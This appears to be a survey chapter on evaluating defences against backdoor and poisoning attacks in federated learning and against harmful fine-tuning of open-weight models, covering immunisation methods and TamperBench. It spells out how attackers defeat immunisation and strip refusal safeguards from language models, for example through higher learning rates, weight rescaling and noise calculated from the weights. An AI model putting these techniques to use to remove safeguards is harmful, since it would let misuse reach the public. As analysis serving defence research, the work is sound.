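Neither Krum nor fine-tuning works alone, but the combination, Krum+, does far better. Krum doesn't keep the backdoor out, but it forces the attacker to plant it so weakly that fine-tuning can remove most of it. When the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, the attack's success rate under Krum+ stayed below 10% with any number of attackers.

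Fenaux and colleagues count a backdoor as defeated if it works less than half the time. Krum+ met that standard in every case in the table, but with eight attackers more than a third of triggered photographs still ended up in the attacker's class. Fenaux and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as limited, at no more than about four points, but that is relative to Krum alone. Plain averaging without fine-tuning reached 83% to 85% in the same tests, so the full defence lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. With only 500 clean photographs, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all eight cases but lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points.

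The attacks in the table target Krum and deviate as far as its rule allows. An attacker who expected the second stage would also look for a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested an existing attack of this kind, Forget-Me-Not, against fine-tuning without Krum. With eight malicious clients, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 35.7%. Forget-Me-Not was designed for ordinary training on one machine, against a version of fine-tuning that did not limit the gradients.

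Fenaux and colleagues expect that their attacker would also defeat MESAS, because they consider MESAS similar in design to Krum. They could not test this, as they found no public code for MESAS. An attacker who saw the honest updates would know the exact range of values for all six measures, which supports their view. But the mixture that gets past Krum only has to lie close to the honest updates, and that doesn't guarantee a normal count of increased weights in every layer. Fenaux and colleagues also criticise MESAS because none of the models in its evaluation exceeded 66% accuracy on photographs. The defence had little to do with this, because averaging only the honest updates in the first test above gave 63.6%, the same accuracy as MESAS.

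## Federated learning under the limits of real deployment

In most of the federated tests described so far, attackers controlled at least 5% of the clients and sometimes almost half, and often every client took part in every round. A keyboard app that trains on people's phones, by contrast, may have a billion installations, and the server picks at most a few thousand for each round. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have tested against attackers who could hardly exist in such a system, and that simple defences stop realistic attackers. Two of the paper's four authors had designed the Min-Max attack, and the other two work at Google, which runs such a keyboard, Gboard.

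### The price of a compromised phone

Researchers assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious when they studied leading attacks on accuracy, and up to 50% when they studied defences. For Gboard, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent a network of infected phones or hide malicious code in a popular app, but would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. The attacker could probably make more money by using the same access to steal bank logins or demand ransoms. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

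"Back to the Drawing Board" considers it realistic for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones. These figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from observed attacks.

Fake clients would be cheaper than phones, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system keeps them out. They argue that a provider that can't do so should fix its checks on clients before it deploys federated learning. Not all researchers have accepted this. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) still assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones.

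Banks or hospitals that train a model together form a much smaller group, of at most 100, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely here, because an attacker would have to take over a professionally maintained system for a long time, or a participant would have to break its contract. They tested only poisoned data from the organisations' own customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging.

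### Attacks on accuracy at realistic shares

The main tests simulated 34,000 clients with handwritten characters, 1,000 with small colour photographs and 5,000 with shopping records. The server randomly selected 25 or 50 clients in each round.

In the new model-poisoning attack, malicious clients train the shared model to make more mistakes and then choose the size of the update. If $\nabla'$ is the malicious update, $f$ the server's rule and $\nabla^b$ the average of the honest updates the attackers can compute from their own clients' data, they look for

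$$\max_{\gamma}\; \big\lVert f(\gamma\nabla', \ldots, \gamma\nabla', \nabla_1, \ldots, \nabla_{n'}) - \nabla^b \big\rVert$$

where $\nabla_1$ to $\nabla_{n'}$ are those honest updates. The attackers therefore know the rule. The simplest rule in the tests, norm bounding, shortens any update longer than a limit $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and then averages. Against this rule the attackers also know $\tau$.

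At the shares of malicious clients considered realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, ten times the realistic share. Accuracy fell by less than five points under norm bounding and did not fall under the other two rules. Norm bounding takes little more computation than a plain average, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates.

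Data poisoning was weaker still. The attackers gave their clients many wrongly labelled examples, because more wrong labels produce a larger update, so limiting how many examples each client may use was an effective defence. Even when 1% of clients were malicious and each held 1,000 times as much data as an honest client, accuracy on handwriting and photographs barely changed under any of the rules tested with large poisoned datasets, including the plain average.

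The evidence that a plain average resists model poisoning is much less convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their introduction that an attack with 0.01% of clients malicious lowered accuracy on handwriting from 83.4% to 73.4%, but their results section gives a loss of about two points for the same attack. They call the plain average highly robust, yet they also say that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service.

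Their measure also makes the plain average look safer than it is, because they compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Against a plain average, a malicious client can multiply its update by $10^{20}$ and ruin the model the first time the server draws that client. With three malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 drawn per round, the chance of drawing at least one is only 0.44% per round, but 89% over 500 rounds. Most training runs would end with a ruined model, but the best round before the attack would still score well. An operator who tests every new model and keeps old copies could go back to that round.

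These results cover only attacks on accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences.

### The arithmetic of random selection

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to backdoors. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, 11 offer no defence against poisoning. They also object that many attack papers let malicious clients take part in a fixed pattern of rounds, whereas in practice the server chooses clients at random.

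They illustrate this with 100 clients, of which the server draws 10 per round. If $m$ of the clients are malicious, the chance of drawing exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{100-m}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

Chen and colleagues say that at least 71 clients must be malicious for the server to draw four or more of them in a round with 99% probability. That figure is right only if the server can draw the same client twice in a round. It can't, so the correct minimum is 69. Their point still holds, because with ten malicious clients the server draws four or more in only 0.8% of rounds.

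Their other figure is misleading. They put the chance of attacking for five rounds running at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call this almost impossible. The calculation holds for one particular client. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them in each round, and the chance of that is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

The probability of this happening in five consecutive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. The attacker doesn't have to choose the five rounds in advance. In 500 rounds, an attacker with ten clients can expect about 22 separate runs of five or more consecutive rounds with at least one malicious client, and about four rounds with at least four.

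Random selection also limits how much an attacker can learn. CHAMP, the backdoor attack that adjusts its camouflage to the results, used a client that saw every version of the shared model. If ten of 100 clients were drawn per round, a single client would see one version in ten, after nine rounds of other clients' training had obscured the effect of its last update. Ten clients who shared what they saw would miss only a third of the versions. But three clients among 34,000, with 50 drawn per round, would see about one version in 230, which would give the attacker almost no feedback to adapt to. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that a phone makes its predictions with a different model from the one in training, so an attacker can't make up for the missed versions by querying the app.

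### Backdoors when nobody can choose the round

Chen and colleagues built a test framework, TFLlib, around random selection. It has 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server averages ten updates per round without any defence. In the practical setting, clients hold different mixtures of data, slower devices do less training, and some updates never arrive because of poor connections. The ideal setting removes most of these differences.

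Most papers report a backdoor's success rate in the last round. TFLlib uses the mean over the last tenth of the rounds, and a measure of how much the rate varies:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}(\text{ASR}_t - \mu)^2}$$

where $R$ is the set of those rounds. If a backdoor works on 20% of triggered inputs in nine rounds and 95% in the tenth, the usual report would say 95%. Here $\mu$ is 27.5% and $\sigma$ is 22.5 points. TFLlib calculates the same two figures for accuracy on clean inputs, to show the cost to honest users. An unstable backdoor can still do harm, of course, if the operator happens to release the model from the tenth round.

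In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended heavily on the data. On hospital records from Texas, three attacks stayed weak at every malicious share:

- DBA, which splits the trigger among several clients
- Replace, which enlarges the malicious update until it dominates the average
- Neurotoxin, which plants the backdoor in weights that honest training seldom changes

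EdgeCase, which uses rare inputs instead of an added pattern, remained effective. On shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy on clean inputs collapsed there too, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

The two settings differ in data, devices and connections, so the comparison can't show how much each matters. Chen and colleagues also leave out the triggers and many of the attack settings, which makes it hard to tell a weak attack from a badly tuned one.

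Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide firmer numbers in *BackFed*. They also drew clients at random, 10% of them malicious, and attacked for 300 rounds after honest training had converged. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 of those rounds.

| Attack | Photographs, plain average | Photographs, norm bounding | Handwriting, plain average | Handwriting, norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
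| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| DBA | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| EdgeCase | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Random selection weakened DBA the most. Its designers had assumed that the server would select all the attackers in the same round, so that the parts of the trigger would reinforce one another. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, the attack grew stronger again.

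A3FL and IBA calculate a trigger that suits the current shared model, so they adapt to the released weights, and they held up far better on photographs than attacks with a fixed trigger. Part of this success has nothing to do with poisoning, because optimised triggers already fooled the model on up to 60% of photographs before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. In practice, the malicious clients must also agree on the trigger, and IBA may keep a client training so long that it misses the server's deadline.

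Norm bounding, which had been enough to protect accuracy, barely affected most of these backdoors. But the malicious share was 100 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, and these tests don't show how well the attacks would work at that level.

### Limited access and limited ingenuity

An attacker faces limits on access and budget: how many clients it can afford, how often the server draws them, how much data each may contribute, and whose updates the attacker can read. These limits depend on the system and its surroundings. An operator can estimate them, and a test should set them realistically, just as the analysis of the intrusion detector limited the attacker's share of the traffic. Assuming that an attacker will keep using an unsuitable trigger, or won't study the server's rule, limits the attacker's ingenuity instead. Nothing in the system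 enforces that limit, so a test should not assume it. Realistic access limits shrink the set of policies $\Pi$ over which the highest attack success rate is taken, but the tester still has to look for the best attack in the smaller set.

Shejwalkar and colleagues largely keep to this, allowing the attacker very few clients but tuning the attack to each rule. Chen and colleagues mostly run existing attacks under tighter conditions, which shows that those attacks become less effective but not that the best available attack does. An attacker whose clients seldom take part together has no reason to keep using DBA, because giving every client the whole trigger, the oldest method in the table above, raises success from 37.8% to 58.2% on photographs and from 0.2% to 65.2% on handwriting.

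Chen and colleagues also rule out enlarged updates, arguing that they reduce accuracy and reveal the attacker. Replace depends on enlargement, so this restriction may explain its failure better than random selection does. The attacker can choose whether to enlarge updates, and the best choice depends on the server. When Dao and colleagues let all the malicious clients attack in a single round with enlarged updates, the backdoor worked on 99.4% of triggered photographs under a plain average and on none under norm bounding. With ordinary updates, sent whenever the server happened to select a malicious client, it worked on 58.2% and 48.9%, respectively. An attacker who knew the server's aggregation rule would therefore enlarge updates under a plain average but not under norm bounding.

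Computing time is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues point out that a complicated attack may take too long on a slow phone. This limits malware that does all its work on the phone, but an attacker could also send the weights to a faster machine, do the computation there, and send the result back.

### The reply from worst-case testing

Random selection of clients sometimes helps the attacker, which can be an argument for testing against stronger attackers. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, start from the extreme case in which the server draws one client per round. If a share $\beta$ of the clients is malicious, the chance of never drawing one in $T$ rounds is $(1-\beta)^T$, which soon approaches zero. Larger samples are safer, but a long training run is still likely to include a round with too many malicious clients. If ten of 100 clients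 are malicious and the server draws ten per round, the chance that at least one of 2,000 rounds includes five or more malicious clients is 74%. The guarantees of robust rules don't cover such a round because they require an honest majority, though later honest training may repair the damage.

Allouah and colleagues calculate how many clients the server should draw to avoid this. Suppose its rule tolerates a malicious share $\alpha$ in each round, where $\alpha$ is above $\beta$ and below one half. With probability at least $p$, no round will exceed that share if the sample size $\hat n$ satisfies

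$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

or if the server simply draws everyone. For 500 rounds, 99% confidence and a rule that tolerates 40%, a malicious share of 10% requires 35 clients per round. A share of 0.1% requires only about five. If Shejwalkar and colleagues have the share right, the danger of an unlucky sample nearly disappears in a system that draws 50 clients at a time.

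The dispute therefore depends on what share of clients attackers can control, and Mouri and colleagues think it could be large. They agree that fake clients have trouble passing verification, but argue that attackers can get around this by infecting genuine phones with malware, and cite real cases of malware that spread silently. Their XFED attack still requires infecting those phones, and their main comparison assumed that 20% of clients were malicious, which is 2,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for this kind of attack. In a group of 20 hospitals, however, one dishonest member makes up 5% of the clients.

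Unrealistically strong attackers also remain useful for judging a defence, as they were in the tests of PoCQ. Published tests do not always make attacks too strong, and *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 leading papers, finds flaws in experimental set-ups that create a false sense of security. But choosing a defence for the worst case can reduce accuracy for every honest user, even if no attacker ever comes. Krum lost accuracy in the PoCQ tests, and it lost more in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on photographs with 1,000 clients, where it reached 46.9%, against 86.6% for both a plain average and norm bounding.

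## Open-weight models altered to resist harmful fine-tuning

The operator of a federated server can't see how clients train, but can choose which of their updates enter the next model. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no such control, because anyone can download a copy, fine-tune it on any data and keep the result. An attacker may train a copy to imitate a living painter or to answer requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse.

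*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also loses the protection of input and output filters, because users can run the model without them, and can't monitor or recall copies. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

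Releasing the weights also lets attackers practise in private. A malicious federated client can read the weights, but it has to wait for the server to select it before trying again. Someone with a downloaded model can restart from the same weights as often as they like, check each result and keep the best. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 40 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

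Many companies also offer fine-tuning on their own servers, where the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. The provider can reject examples, limit how long training runs, test the result and close the customer's account. It can also change the training itself, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) do in *Antibody* by weakening the influence of harmful examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. Once the weights are public, only changes made before release still protect them.

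### Training against a simulated attacker

Immunisation means changing a model's weights before release so that later harmful fine-tuning works badly. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) credits the idea to Amber Zheng and Raymond Yeh, whose method IMMA (2024) protects text-to-image models. The developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, on harmful examples it has collected, and then adjusts the original weights to make that fine-tuning less successful.

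Let $\theta$ be the weights the developer releases, $\phi$ the weights the attacker ends up with, and $R_{\text{sim}}(\theta)$ all the weights that the simulated attacker could reach from $\theta$. In general form, the developer's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\phi \,\in\, R_{\text{sim}}(\theta)} \Big( L_{\text{main}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \Big)$$

$L_{\text{main}}$ is small when the released model does its ordinary work well, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is small when the attacker's model has the harmful ability. The attacker maximises the expression by minimising $L_{\text{harm}}$. The developer looks for weights from which even the attacker's best result is poor, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for this.

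A real attacker can also reach weights outside $R_{\text{sim}}$, by using other data or other training settings. If $R_{\text{real}}$ is this larger set, then

$$\min_{\phi \,\in\, R_{\text{real}}(\theta)} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \;\le\; \min_{\phi \,\in\, R_{\text{sim}}(\theta)} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

and nothing in the developer's training limits the gap between the two sides.

Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, object to one gap in particular. Earlier methods simulate a short attack, while people who fine-tune models run thousands of updates and overcome the protection. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make harmful training contractive. A training step $T$ is contractive if it always brings two sets of weights closer together by some factor $q$ below 1:

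$$\lVert T(w) - T(w') \rVert \le q\, \lVert w - w' \rVert$$

Each step is then at most $q$ times as long as the last. If the first has length $s$, training can never get further than $s/(1-q)$ from its starting point. With $q = 0.9$, that limit is ten times the length of the first step. An attacker cannot get past the limit by training for longer, but can change $q$ through the choice of data and learning rate (the factor that sets the length of each step).

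### Making harmful training slow

CondNum, the method in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tries to slow down harmful training by changing the shape of its error. Suppose a model has two weights and the error on the harmful task is

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100x^2 + y^2)$$

The error curves 100 times as sharply along $x$ as along $y$, and this ratio is called the condition number. With a learning rate above 0.02, $x$ would overshoot zero by more at every step, so the attacker has to use a smaller one, say 0.01. This corrects $x$ in one step but removes only 1% of the error in $y$ per step, leaving 37% after 100 steps. If the condition number were 10,000 and the attacker lowered the learning rate to match, 99% would be left after 100 steps. CondNum raises the condition number for the harmful task in an image classifier and keeps it low for the classifier's original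 task.

A high condition number doesn't always slow the attacker down. If training starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, for example, the first step reaches the best point. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a high condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, because the usual proof gives only an upper bound on the remaining error. Their method, BECON, also flattens the harmful error around the released weights, so that the attacker's first steps gain little. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) adds that protection based on the condition number may not persist.

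The condition number also depends on the units of the weights. If the attacker writes $y$ as $10u$ and trains $u$ instead, the error becomes $50(x^2 + u^2)$. The condition number falls to 1, and a single step with the same learning rate of 0.01 reduces the error to zero. Changing the units doesn't alter what the model computes, and a developer can't stop someone with a copy of the weights from doing it.

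### Imitating a painter's style

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunisation methods by changing one part of the attacker at a time. In the first experiments, the developer removed a painter's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion and then immunised the model with IMMA or CLAMP. The attacker tried to restore the style by fine-tuning the model on 20 pictures. Like most such attackers, it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

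Li and colleagues measured protection by the similarity gap ratio,

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U(M_{\text{prim}}) - U(M_{\text{immu}})}{U(M_{\text{prim}})} \times 100$$

The effect of immunisation is measured by comparing how closely a model's pictures resemble the reference pictures after fine-tuning, with and without immunisation. The ratio is the percentage by which immunisation lowers this similarity. Zero means immunisation has no effect, and a negative ratio means the immunised model is easier to misuse. By one measure of similarity, fine-tuning for Van Gogh's style reached 0.49 without immunisation and 0.35 with IMMA, a ratio of about 28%. By another measure the ratio was only 3.6%, and the published figures average three measures.

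The table gives the ratios averaged over five artists. The second column shows what the attacker does with the weights apart from training them.

| Attacker's change | Further use of the weights | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (settings of the original studies) | none | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training pictures from another generator | none | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | none | 9.1 | 23.6 |
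| Random noise added to the pictures | none | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Noise calculated to suit the released model | reads them | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Other pictures, other captions and calculated noise together | reads them | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate three times higher | none | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | none | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Attention weights rescaled by a factor of ten | edits them | 8.1 | 9.6 |

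Immunisation was only partly effective, since even the unchanged attacker recovered much of the style. Every change to the attack weakened it further. The most effective change, a higher learning rate, didn't require looking at the weights, so someone who had never heard of IMMA but always trained at that rate would have removed most of its protection. That person would be a fixed attacker, but a different one from the attacker the developer had simulated.

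At the higher learning rate, the similarity of the imitations rose by between 0.038 and 0.209 for the immunised models, but changed by only −0.024 to +0.002 for models without immunisation. Li and colleagues suggest that larger steps may carry the training out of the region in which the immunisation works. They left the number of passes through the data unchanged, so this result doesn't refute the claim that CLAMP withstands long fine-tuning, but it does show that withstanding longer fine-tuning at one learning rate is little help if the attacker can choose another.

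An attacker who can read the weights can calculate noise by looking for small changes to the pictures that increase the immunised model's error, so that fine-tuning on them changes the weights more and in a different direction. Calculated and random noise were limited to the same strength, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of how much reading the weights helps the attacker. Calculated noise lowered the ratio by three or four points more than random noise on average, and it lowered the ratio more for every artist under both methods.

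Rescaling resembles the change of units from $y$ to $u$. An attention layer, the part of the network that relates positions in its input, multiplies several blocks of weights together. The attacker can multiply some of these blocks by ten and divide their partners by ten without changing the layer's output. Later updates to the shrunken blocks then have ten times the effect, and fine-tuning takes a path the developer did not prepare for.

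An attacker who tried all these changes and kept the best result for each artist would face an average ratio of 2.4 under IMMA and 7.4 under CLAMP. These averages slightly exaggerate the attacker's success, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is likely to be low partly by chance. However, Li and colleagues did not test a higher learning rate together with different pictures and captions, which might have lowered the ratios further. For one artist, Kelly McKernan, some of CLAMP's protection survived, as no single change or tested combination brought the ratio below 16.9.

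MIMA, which protects several artists at once, did worse. Its average ratio over four groups of artists was 20.8 against the unchanged attacker, 8.2 when the captions left out the artists' names, and −5.3 at the highest learning rate. At that rate, the immunised model learned every artist's style better than the model without immunisation did.

The protection can be narrow, depending mostly on whether the captions name the artist. Li and colleagues found that immunisation had strengthened the model's response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names and about 1 for random directions. An attacker can leave out the name and describe thick paint and swirling brushstrokes instead.

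A developer could prepare for these changes. Li and colleagues immunised a model with IMMA using five captions instead of one, but the average ratio against captions without a name was 8.8, no better than before. This was a weak test because all five captions contained the artist's name. Their test with the learning rate was more convincing. When developer and attacker both used the rate three times higher than the original, the ratios were 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, so knowing the attacker's exact learning rate did not restore the protection.

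### Image classifiers

For CondNum, reading the weights mattered much more. The developer released a classifier that turns each picture into 512 numbers, called features. The attacker trained only a simple final layer on these features to recognise new classes. The "harmful" tasks were recognising car models, dishes and flowers, which stood in for abilities a developer might want to withhold.

| Task | Accuracy without immunisation | SGR, unchanged attacker | SGR, another training algorithm | SGR, noise calculated from the weights |
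|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 28.3% | 21.0 | 14.5 | −2.3 |
| Dishes | 47.7% | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Flowers | 75.2% | 5.6 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Cars (photos from the internet) | 11.7% | 35.6 | 10.1 | 26.6 |

Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference on dishes and flowers, so the attacker's success there depended on reading the weights. CondNum concentrates the features in a few directions, which leaves the final layer little to work with. A standard measure of how many directions they occupy is

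$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} G)^2}{\lVert G \rVert_F^2}$$

where $G$ is the matrix of products between features. It equals $k$ when the features are spread evenly over $k$ directions. For Stanford Cars, immunisation lowered this number from 2.02 to 1.49. The calculated noise, which changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, raised it to 3.20. For the photos from the internet, the noise made up only about half the loss, and most of the protection survived.

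The other training algorithm, Adam, works without such a calculation. It gives each weight its own step length, which is roughly equivalent to choosing new units for each weight during training. Neither change worked better on every task, so testing only one would have made CondNum look safer than it was on at least one task.

The developer also needs suitable harmful examples, and may not have the ones the attacker uses. Li and colleagues immunised classifiers with synthetic images generated from the class names. Even against an attacker who changed nothing else, CondNum's ratio fell from 21.0 to 6.7 on Stanford Cars, from 35.6 to 6.5 on the internet photos, and from 5.6 to −5.0 on flowers.

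### Safeguards in language models

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models trained to refuse harmful requests. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the immunised models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of new requests. After fine-tuning on examples adapted to the released weights, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 82%. Randomly altered examples, selected from the same number of candidates but without gradients, led to rates 46 to 67 percentage points lower than the adapted examples did.

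The first of these tests used too weak an attack to show much about protection. In one model, CLAMP had an SGR of about 80 with a harmful-answer rate of 1.2%, which means that the same attack reached only about 6% on the model without immunisation.

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, deals with this problem by searching for strong attacks. It covers 21 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences. It tests each model against nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless text to test whether honest users damage the safeguards by accident. The last leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal representation of the input.

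For each model and each of eight fine-tuning attacks, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Hossain and colleagues kept the combination that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. The limit matters because a damaged model may agree to every request and still be useless to a criminal. Without the limit, the attack selected for Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score from 59% to 18%. A ninth attack required too much computation to search and ran with fixed settings, so its weaker results may understate the danger.

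Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. No attack was strongest on every model, though one was strongest on 14. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave results similar to those for 8 billion.

The models' rankings depended on the test. Before any tampering, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.64 and the base version 0.31, but after the worst attack all the models of that size without added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models generally scored lower after an attack than their base versions. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models scored higher than the base models. They mostly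 refused about as often, but wrote better harmful answers.

The smallest models also looked safer than they were. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused almost equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and convincing, not because it had a better safeguard.

The ranking of defences also changed when the attack grew stronger. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster then lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no tuned defence brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. The weakened attack is unrealistic for someone with a downloaded copy, but a provider that trains models on its own servers could enforce similar limits by screening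 examples and stopping the training early. The same defence might therefore be useful to such a provider but do almost nothing in a released model.

### Withholding part of the model

Between full release and hosted fine-tuning, a developer can publish most of the weights and keep control of a small part. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose a release of this kind, with a protected layer inserted near the end of a language model. If $h$ is the model's internal representation at some position in the text, the layer computes

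$$O(h) = (h W h^{\mathsf{T}})\, h$$

with a fixed matrix $W$. During fine-tuning, the signal that tells earlier layers how to change has to pass back through this layer, and every term of it contains either $hW$ or $hW^{\mathsf{T}}$. The developer collects representations of known harmful examples and chooses $W$ so that both products are zero for them. Harmful examples then have no effect on the earlier layers, where almost all the weights are. A second component undoes the distortion that the first one causes in the model's ordinary output.

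New harmful examples won't give a value of exactly zero, so the developer blocks everything below a chosen threshold. Huang and colleagues report that in six combinations of model and dataset, attacks succeeded about as rarely after fine-tuning as before release.

Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected layer, on the grounds that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also assume that the attacker has only about 100 harmful examples and one graphics processor. Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on how the developer protects the layer. If encryption or special hardware keeps it out of reach, the exclusion reflects a limit on the attacker's access, like the share of clients an attacker controls in federated learning. If the layer is only marked as frozen in a file that anyone can download, the test covers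 only attackers who choose to leave it frozen. Huang and colleagues mention freezing and encryption among the possible protections, but they evaluate the blocking mechanism rather than a finished product.

### What immunisation costs attackers and honest users

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Huang and colleagues likewise claim only to make it harder for attackers. That could be worthwhile, because most people who would misuse a model have limited skill and money, and an attacker with ample resources could train a separate harmful model anyway.

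But the extra work has to be substantial to deter attackers, and in the experiments with painters' styles there was almost none. Training at a higher learning rate takes no more computing time than training at the original one, and finding the rate takes a few attempts. One person can also remove a safeguard and publish the resulting model, so that others can download it without doing the extra work themselves. Casper and colleagues note that people have already released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Attackers could also start from another open model that nobody has immunised.

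Claims about how much computing time and how many examples an attacker needs are also hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues recount Casper and colleagues' finding that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred. A developer who wants to claim that a defence raises these requirements would need to report them for the least demanding attack that anyone has found.

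The case for immunisation is stronger when users have no harmful intent. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, but an honest user has no reason to search for settings that weaken them further. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the CRL defence had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85.

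A developer can also leave harmful knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to supply it as well as remove a refusal. Casper and colleagues judge that this gives more lasting protection when the developer filters out whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer, and removing knowledge of hacking could also remove knowledge that defenders need. One attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

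Immunisation makes every copy of a model less capable for honest users, whether or not anyone attacks it. TAR, which trains a language model against simulated tampering, reduced the worst harmfulness score in TamperBench by 0.12. It also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any fine-tuning. Wrongly formatted answers explain part of this drop, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from around 40% to below 10%, and malicious attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. Ordinary training on CTRL's data did similar damage, so the data or settings may have contributed more than the method.

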